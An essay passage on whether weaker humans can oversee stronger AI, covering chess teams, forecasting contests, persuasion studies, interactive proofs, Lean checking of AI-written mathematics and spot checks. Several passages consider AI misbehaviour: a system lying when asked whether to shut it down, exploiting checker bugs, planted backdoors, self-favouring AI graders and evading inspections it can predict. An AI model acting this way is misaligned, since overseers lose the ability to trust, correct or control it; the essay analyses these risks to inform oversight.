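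Critics object that this makes the claim true by definition. Anyone who copies Stockfish's moves should score about 50 percent against another copy of Stockfish, even without knowing the rules of chess. The team is as strong as the machine, but the human contributes nothing. Copying also requires a tool that is as strong as the opponent and acts in its user's interest. People who distrust the strongest system available have to choose between a weaker tool and a copy of that system.

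The claim does lead to testable predictions, though. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines far outperform people mainly at tasks that need great speed, as they think chess does, and that few real-world tasks are like this. In many other areas, they say, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams or using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

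Speed doesn't convincingly explain every case where AI has outperformed people. Mathematicians had decades to work on some of the problems that AI has recently solved, so lack of time can't be the only thing that held them back. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics is one of the few exceptions, but then we would need a way to tell in advance which tasks are exceptions.

### What became of human-machine teams in chess

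In June 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, in which each could consult a chess program. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0. Six games are too few to prove much, but the programs probably helped Topalov more, because they protected both players from the tactical mistakes that Kasparov usually punished. A supervisor weaker than the AI system would want a tool that likewise helps the weaker side more.

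In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong programs, but two American amateurs won, playing as ZackS. They were skilled at running several programs, comparing the results and deciding which lines to examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method could beat both a strong computer on its own and strong players who used their computers less well. The programs of 2005 still made mistakes that a careful operator could find by checking one program against another.

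This advantage didn't last. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for human-machine teams over programs alone. In a 2017 freestyle tournament a program finished first and the best team with a human finished third. Kasparov still said that year that a team with the right operator could beat the best machines. Most games at this level end in draws, so one tournament isn't enough to show when people stopped helping. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human can now hardly do better than defer to the program.

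In those tournaments, the teams could use programs about as good as their opponents'. A group facing a far stronger AI system may have only weaker tools, and an experiment in July 2014 came closer to that situation. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes how Naroditsky, a grandmaster, played Stockfish 5, rated 3290, with help from Rybka 3, a 2008 program rated about 3050. By the Elo formula, Rybka alone had an expected score of about 20 percent. Naroditsky lost the first two games, but Rybka might easily have lost both without him, so his account of when he trusted the program is more informative than the results.

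In the first game he panicked and "blindly followed" Rybka's top suggestion, which lost him a pawn and, in his view, the game. Later, having lost faith in the program, he rejected advice that was right. But he also saw an attack coming that Rybka missed.

For the second game, Naroditsky chose a blocked position where calculation would matter less. Rybka recommended a capture there, and he correctly rejected it. He held on until move 56, when he was tired and quickly played a pawn move that Rybka briefly ranked best. The move gave up a probable draw, and he wrote that he would never have played it if he had thought about the position himself.

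So Naroditsky knew things that his program didn't, but he couldn't reliably tell when to use them. This is hard for anyone whose tool is usually right. Suppose a decision has two options, the tool chooses correctly 95 percent of the time, the person does so 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in two kinds of case:

- The person is right and the tool is wrong in 0.80 × 0.05, or 4 percent of decisions.
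- The tool is right and the person is wrong in 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 percent of decisions.

Someone who overrode the tool in exactly the right cases would raise the team's accuracy from 95 to 99 percent. But the person knows only that they and the tool disagree, and in those cases the tool is right almost five times as often as the person. Overriding the tool therefore helps only if the person is almost five times as likely to override it when they are right as when they are wrong. If the tool improves to 99 percent accuracy, the required ratio rises to about 25. The person knows as much as before, but has fewer errors to catch and must be much better at recognising them. A similar change probably happened in chess as the programs improved.

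### Ten professional forecasters against ten bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has tested teams of people against teams of AI systems several times since 2024. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their excellent records and gave them three days to answer each of 99 questions. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. The bots, programs that gather news and use AI models to make forecasts, answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

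Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on these 99 could not affect which bots were selected. It then combined each team's forecasts, for example by taking the median (the middle value) on yes-or-no questions.

The *head-to-head score* compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}$$

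A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For example, if the professionals gave an event a 70 percent chance, the bots gave it 57 percent and it happened, the bots would score about −20. Confident mistakes lower the score much more. If the professionals had given the same event a 10 percent chance and the bots 1 percent, the score would be about −230.

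*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for every season in which the two teams met. The table's last column converts each average into how far the bots' probability for the actual outcome typically fell short.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Typical shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
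| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 | 0.3% |

For summer 2026 the *p*-value was 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large 93.5 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that the teams were equal. Either team could have been about six points better, based on the rough interval in the table, which is calculated from the *p*-value. But a professional lead of 20 points, like the one in 2025, is very hard to reconcile with the result.

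Individual professionals did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four of ten did so in summer. Pooling forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals could read one another's forecasts before Metaculus combined them, so they may already have had most of the benefit of pooling.

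Larger teams of bots did worse. In summer the ten best bots scored −0.26, but all 274 together scored −12.08, a shortfall of about 11 percent. In spring, performance began to fall once a team had more than about ten bots and levelled off at around fifty. A median counts a bad forecaster as much as a good one. If the ten best bots give an event an 80 percent chance and the other 264 give it about 60, the median will still be about 60. Many bots also use similar models and read the same news, so the weaker ones' errors probably don't cancel out.

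### Is AI about to pull ahead?

So far Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held in these contests, because the bots have not meaningfully outperformed the professionals. Both sides should expect the bots to catch up, so catching up would not support critics who say that AI has already begun to prove the prediction wrong. After that, the bots should stay level if chance limits everyone's accuracy and trained people are near the limit, but pass them if people were ahead only because the bots were still immature. The bots' gain from spring to summer was about one point (*p* = 0.784), far too small to distinguish these possibilities.

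The contests are also an imperfect test of geopolitical forecasting. Typical spring questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares before a certain date. The bots did better than the professionals at predicting numbers, with a score of 3.47, but worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). Election questions are usually yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so people might still have a small edge on them. But there were only nine multiple-choice questions, so the result on those could easily be luck.

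The Metaculus professionals may have used AI too. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the professionals did so, then bots working alone roughly matched ten people who were using AI and also consulting one another. That result would be literally consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it would suggest that the humans no longer added much.

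In 2025 de Neufville thought that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success.) He used to consider human judgment essential, but now suspects that people often use it as a shortcut because proper analysis would take too long. He says a bot can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. So even if bots and people are equally accurate on each question, bots can answer far more questions.

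Claims about profits are harder to assess. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the founder of one forecasting company told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Founders whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it, so such stories are weak evidence of how bots do on average.

### The comparison with superforecasters

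The Forecasting Research Institute maintains another long-running comparison, ForecastBench, between AI systems and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, had *p* = 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy. The systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had *p*-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

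ForecastBench has two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* are about regularly published figures such as share prices, where machines have a clear advantage because they can look up and compare a lot of data. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often require judgment about a one-off event. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, although the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

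The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024. The AI systems of 2026 answered later questions, so the institute has to compare the two groups using a statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the argument, but the objection is a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, and a comparison with people working alone can't refute it. The Metaculus contests are better evidence here, because a team answered the same questions as the bots at the same time. (Good Judgment also cites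 the Metaculus professionals' lead "by a large margin", but by 2026 that lead had almost disappeared.)

Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying. On ForecastBench, forecasters can see the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Copying the price would have been a good strategy, since 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they saw and none demonstrably beat it. A market price combines the judgments of many traders, most of whom were presumably human until recently, so an AI system that copies it may get some of its accuracy from a human crowd.

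As a counterexample, Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters held at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90. On the Metaculus score, giving the right outcome 100 percent instead of 90 is worth about ten points. But a forecaster who gives 100 percent to something that doesn't happen gets an infinitely bad score, so one success at that level of confidence is weak evidence of better forecasting.

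### What parity allows

When people and AI are equally accurate, a mixed team has a good chance of beating both. A forecasting team doesn't have to decide who is right, as a chess player choosing between two moves does, because it can average the forecasts. Suppose that a person's typical error is *h*, the AI's is *a*, neither leans consistently too high or too low, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. Giving some weight to the person's forecast improves on the AI's forecast alone if

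$$r < \frac{a}{h}$$

When the person and the AI are equally accurate, *a*/*h* is 1, so the person's forecast helps unless the two always make exactly the same errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two forecasts would cut the variance of the error by a quarter. But if the person's typical error is three times the AI's, the person's forecast helps only when the correlation is below one third. The errors of people and AI systems that read the same news could easily be more correlated than that. Using AI for research will make people more accurate, but it may also make their errors more like the AI's.

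Trained teams have kept roughly level with AI on short-term forecasting questions with clear answers, which is a good reason to keep people on forecasting teams for now. But this gives little reason to think that people could supervise a far stronger system, because an AI that only matches them at forecasting isn't far stronger at that task. In chess, where the best programs are far stronger than people, nobody can make up much of the gap, even with the help of a program.

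People may still be better than AI at *conditional* forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. An example is whether crime would rise if a city cut its police budget. Supervisors need such forecasts to decide whether to let an AI system carry out a plan. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI is still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters, though they had not yet finished the experiment that would measure this.

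Neither human nor AI forecasters are good at predicting AI progress. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. A supervisor preparing for next year's systems will get little help from a mixed team of humans and AIs if all its members underestimate progress in the same way.

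### Can AI talk people into harming themselves?

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction has been tested less thoroughly. Many persuasion experiments ask people only whether their opinion has changed, so participants have nothing at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise one such evaluation, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests people said whether they believed a claim, and in others they could donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so a donation is weak evidence that an AI system could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

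An experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, published in 2025, has the same limitation. About 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 percent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. But participants only had to report how much they agreed with a statement, so changing their minds had no consequences for them.

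In another 2025 experiment, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while either a person or an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders also earned money for success. People followed the AI's advice more often than the human persuaders' advice, whether it was right or wrong, and those the AI steered towards wrong answers earned less.

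This comes closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but it doesn't quite refute them. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, whereas the prediction is about trained people, especially teams. The stakes were also small. People who gave a wrong answer believed it was right, so this counts as acting against their own interest only if the prediction includes deception. It probably should, because a hostile system would have good reason to deceive people about what they stood to lose.

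Critics also cite cases in which conversations with chatbots have been linked to suicides, including that of a fourteen-year-old, and to an attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases can't show whether chatbots persuade people better than skilled humans do, since con artists and cult leaders also talk people into ruinous acts. To find out, researchers would have to compare AI with experienced persuaders on decisions with serious consequences, and few ethics committees would allow the most informative experiments.

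An AI system might not need to be more persuasive than a person, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once, while a con artist can work on only a few people. If one person in a thousand would give it access to something important, and it can talk to a thousand people who have such access, it would succeed about once on average. The prediction could therefore be correct about each conversation while the group remains poorly protected. Requiring two people to approve access would help a lot if their decisions were independent, because the chance of persuading both people in a given pair would then be one in a million.

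### Does someone who defers still supervise?

A chess player who copies Stockfish can win games without being able to judge any of its moves, so the player isn't really supervising the program. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a person who has to approve every decision an AI system makes either becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer periodic audits and monitoring that brings in a person when something looks wrong.

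People can supervise a forecasting tool without checking each forecast as it is made. They can record its forecasts, score them once the outcomes are known, and replace the tool if it does badly. But small problems take a long time to find. In the spring contest, the uncertainty was about 3.6 points either way after 99 questions. Reducing that to one point would take nearly 1,300 questions, and the tool might have changed several times before the outcomes were known.

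A person can also compare tools, as the amateurs did in 2005. If one company's AI tool gives an event a 20 percent chance and another's gives it 70 percent, someone who couldn't make either forecast can still ask what each tool assumed and check the facts behind it. That person is then supervising part of the work, provided they can act on what they find. But if both tools rely on the same false report, there will be no disagreement to investigate.

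An AI tool's good record is least helpful when the tool has a reason to behave differently on an important decision. Suppose it has honestly answered a thousand routine questions about elections and share prices, and its supervisors then ask whether they should turn it off. Its record shows how well it answers questions when it has nothing to lose by telling the truth. Supervisors who have got used to deferring to it would need another way to check its answer about being turned off.

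## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Supervisors don't need to rely on a system's record if they can check its answer directly. For example, anyone checking a completed sudoku can ignore where it came from. Every row, column and 3-by-3 box in the 9-by-9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour, but checking a solution only requires looking for repeats in the 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirming that the solver kept the printed digits.

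The check works equally well whether a brilliant liar or an honest beginner filled in the sudoku. It also suits a group, because 27 people could each check one row, column or box and finish in seconds. They wouldn't need to vote, since one person who finds a repeat proves the solution wrong, whatever the others think. The crowd that played Kasparov had no such test, and it lost after voting down a drawing move that one of its coaches had recommended.

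### Answers that come with a certificate

The yes-or-no questions that resemble sudoku in this way form a class that computer scientists call NP. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a *certificate* that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this puzzle have a solution?" is in NP, and the certificate is a completed grid. For a grid with *N* symbols, the computer checks 3*N* rows, columns and boxes with *N* cells each. Going from 9 symbols to 25 raises the number of cell checks from 243 to 1,875, while the number of ways to fill a half-empty grid rises from about 10³⁸ to about 10⁴³⁶.

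Clever solvers don't try every possibility, so these numbers don't prove that finding a solution is hard. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. AI systems have recently produced evidence on both sides. 3-SAT, a well-known problem in NP, is to decide whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every method for solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, so the gap between checking and finding is smaller there than many had assumed. A month later, systems from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the result concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. A polynomial number of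 additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant but not the permanent.

Supervisors' ability to check answers doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. If it did, checking a sudoku would be as easy as it is now, and finding the solution would become easier for everyone. A bigger limitation is that only a "yes" answer is guaranteed to have a short certificate. If a solver reports that a puzzle has no solution, there may be no short proof of that. Supervisors often want this kind of assurance, such as that a program has no security hole or that a plan has no harmful side effects.

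### Questioning a prover that nobody trusts

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a weak checker can verify many more claims if it can ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that may be arbitrarily powerful and may lie. The verifier can choose its questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a tiny chance of getting a false claim accepted.

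This small example uses a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. When *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + 2*x* + 3*y* + 1 gives the values 1, 3, 4 and 7, which add up to 15. In this example, the verifier can calculate *g* only once and has to get the total from the prover. Both work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

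1. The prover claims that the total is 15.
2. It adds the cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 while leaving *x* open, and sends the result, 5*x* + 5. The verifier tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 5 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 15.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and puts it in for *x*. The prover's formula gives 40, so the prover now has to show that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 40.
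4. The prover sends a formula for *g*(7, *y*), which is 10*y* + 15. The verifier tries 0 and 1, gets 15 and 25, and confirms that they add up to 40.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 20, for *y*. The formula gives 215, which is 13 modulo 101. The verifier then calculates *g*(7, 20) itself, also gets 13, and accepts the claim.

A prover that falsely claims a total of 16 can't send 5*x* + 5, because 5 and 10 don't add up to 16. It has to send a different straight line, such as 6*x* + 5. (The verifier rejects anything but a straight line, since *g* contains no squares.) Two different lines agree for at most one of the 101 possible values of *x*. At *x* = 7 the false line gives 47 instead of the correct 40, so the prover has to defend a new false claim. It might send 17*y* + 15, which passes the test because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 47. But at *y* = 20 this line gives 52,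 while the verifier's own calculation gives 13, so the verifier rejects the claim. The prover's chance of avoiding detection is at most 1 in 101 in each round, or about 2 percent over both rounds.

Adding four numbers would have been quicker. But with 100 variables instead of two, the total has about 10³⁰ terms, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of *g*. Working modulo a prime near 10¹⁸ cuts the chance of a successful lie to about one in 10¹⁶. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include deciding who wins from a given position in many board games, on boards of any size, as long as the games can't last too long. Research on debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, starts from a related result.

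So a weak party can, in principle, check a far stronger one, and extra intelligence doesn't help the stronger party lie. But this requires the verifier's choices to be unpredictable, because a prover that knew the verifier would pick 7 could send a false line that gives the right value at 7. The honest prover also has to do the enormous calculation, and Stockfish can't do that for chess; it usually finds a good move without proving that it's good. Most importantly, both sides need an exact formula for what they disagree about, and nobody has one for whether a company should turn off its AI system.

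### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

Mathematicians do have exact statements, and in the autumn of 2026 they had to check a great deal of work they hadn't been able to produce. In September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

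Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. With so many failures, even good reviewers can let through a lot of errors. Suppose that the model had handed in 4,000 finished-looking proofs, of which 372 were right, and that reviewers caught 99 percent of the wrong ones. They would still have passed 36 wrong proofs, about one in eleven of those they accepted. (The model probably gave up on many problems openly, which would make the reviewers' job easier.)

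Computers did part of the checking. About 45 percent of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Fortnow listed the results in theoretical computer science and some related fields, and marked the groups of papers that had Lean code. OpenAI had also consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the results. The group's members called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

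OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, along with a construction that two other papers took from it. People who check only whether each paper follows from the results it cites could wrongly approve the two dependent papers.

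None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. This is weak evidence for Lean, because there was only one original error. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one of those anyway. A better reason to trust Lean is the way it works.

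### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that people could in theory check one by hand, but that there are too many steps. In Lean, a part of the program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Authors can build on a shared library, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors. The kernel applies the same check whether a proof comes from a famous professor, an anonymous volunteer or an AI system.

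Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales cites the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the company's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need about 200 days to read that proof. Ordinary mathematicians can use the same tools on their own work, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

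A mechanical check also changes how a group can work together. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result. In it, Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, says that one mathematician can plan a project while strangers around the world fill in the missing pieces. If Lean's kernel accepts a piece, nobody has to know who wrote it. The group doesn't have to recognise a good proof either, so one member's success is enough even if the majority would have rejected it.

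The kernel can catch human errors too. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the thousands of journal pages that prove the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom has produced a complete formal proof with 43.1 million lines. While producing it, the team found an issue in a published argument and had to take another route, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

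### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement matches what they meant. Xena gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. It is false because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

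People would notice this mistake, because Lean wouldn't accept any proof of a false statement. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous. Suppose someone fixed the problem with 0 but added a condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *aⁿ* alone is bigger than *cⁿ*, so the statement is true and a beginner could prove it. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

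OpenAI's papers had a milder problem. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that this code stated the main theorems, and Xena suspects that the company released the papers before finishing the formalisations. But anyone who assumed that a main theorem had been formally checked because it came with Lean code would have been wrong about roughly one theorem in eight.

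Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, fewer than one in 7,000 of the whole. A small team of specialists could divide them up. But by 12 November, the Xena post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. According to the post, the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. That is evidence against a wrong definition that leaves a group off the list, because the claim that the list is complete would then be false and have no proof. It is not evidence against a wrong definition that lets in too many groups, since this would make the claim easier to prove and Lean would accept it.

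Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, also regards incorrect translation into Lean as the main risk. He points to an argument by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen that a Lean formalisation did not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. Such a mismatch would mean that Lean had checked a different argument from the one people were reading. If the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem is still true, but readers can't assume that the written proof is correct.

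People also have to run the check themselves. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof passed. There is no reason to suspect anything in this case, but a group that distrusted an AI system wouldn't want to check its work on a computer from the system's owner. The group would also need to isolate the code, as the author did, because unfamiliar code can delete files.

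Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee, and it may have others. Honest authors would rarely stumble on such a bug, but an AI system rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof has a reason to look for one. This is again the difference between average and worst-case strength. A second checker, written by other people, would help a lot because a false proof would then have to exploit flaws in both.

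Finally, Lean can't show which theorems are worth proving. People already knew this for most of these results, because they had stated the problems years earlier, agreed on their meaning and worked out what would follow from a solution. If AI systems start to invent their own concepts and prove theorems about them, people will have no earlier statement to compare with the new one. The formal library could also fill up with poor definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warn that a badly managed one would probably do "lasting damage".

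### Understanding and simplifying AI proofs

A group can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. One of OpenAI's papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The paper came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of this conjecture for many years, found the paper unclear and full of references to earlier work that it didn't explain. Gasarch adds that Fortnow asked another AI model, Claude, for a more readable version and got one.

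Mathematicians have understood some results quickly. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, October 2026) reports that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came out on 26 October with a Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. According to Aaronson, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

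Simplifying a proof is a good test of understanding, because people have to know which parts of an argument are necessary before they can remove the rest. It is also a partly independent check, since a shorter proof may avoid a mistake in the longer one. Simplifying a proof is much easier than finding the first one, because someone who already knows that the statement is true, and which methods lead to it, can skip the dead ends that took up most of the earlier effort.

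But simplifiers in 2026 can use AI too, so their speed doesn't measure what people could do alone. Famous results also attract far more readers than other results do. If each result took five experts a month to understand, all 372 would take about 155 years of expert work. The model produced each one in hours. Even when every problem's answer is easier to check than to find, a system can produce work faster than people can understand it.

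### Work that people have to grade by hand

Most work has nothing like Lean to check it. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines many benchmarks, most of them scored automatically, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable, and no model met the standard on any task.

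The graders also found that, on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Every sentence in a report can be correct despite these faults, so an automatic test that compares answers with a key may miss them. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A company that chose between Astra and Fable by the index would have missed a large difference in their performance on work like Epoch's. But Epoch's staff do this kind of work themselves and know what a good result looks like. The models fell short of them, so the staff were judging work below their own standard. Their judgments show that expert graders can notice things that benchmarks miss, but are only weak evidence that experts could grade work far above their own level.

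Grading by hand is also slow, but AI graders can be biased. Epoch found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. A company that relied on their grades might have wrongly concluded that they already outperformed its staff.

### Is checking easier in general?

People who are hopeful about supervision often point out that in many areas, checking work is easier than producing it. Diners can judge a meal they couldn't cook, and patients can tell whether a treatment has stopped the pain. Sceptics reply that we remember the cases where checking is easy. In computer science, checking can be harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that obviously stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Similarly, an engineer may find it easier to write a safe program than to confirm that a stranger's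 program is safe.

Flaws are especially hard to find when the author wants to hide them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant wrong behaviour in it that they can trigger at will and that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. So for some kinds of work, a weaker party can't check the result by testing alone.

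Long plans are hard to check because each step may look fine even when the whole plan is not. The auditor who approved every purchase but overlooked the harbour could easily check each one. Dividing a plan among more auditors would make the problem worse if none of them saw the whole. Some effects also show up too late. If a new way of teaching children to read causes harm that shows up five years later, and schools replace their AI system every six months, they will have gone through ten systems before they know how well the first one did.

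The best reply to Turing's example is that supervisors don't have to accept arbitrary work. They can accept only programs that come with a proof of safety, as journals could accept only theorems that come with Lean code. A far stronger system should be better than people at putting work in a form people can check, so it seems right to give it that burden. But people will lose good work whose quality nobody can demonstrate, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. They also have to define "safe", and a definition that is too weak will let bad programs through, like the false version of Fermat's theorem.

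Spot checks can catch some hidden flaws. Suppose supervisors can inspect one action in ten, chosen at random, and recognise a bad one when they see it. A system that misbehaves 50 times has a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, chance of escaping notice, while one that misbehaves once has a 90 percent chance. Random inspection therefore works well against repeated misbehaviour, such as careless work or steady theft, but badly against a single decisive act. It also fails if the system can tell which actions people will inspect.

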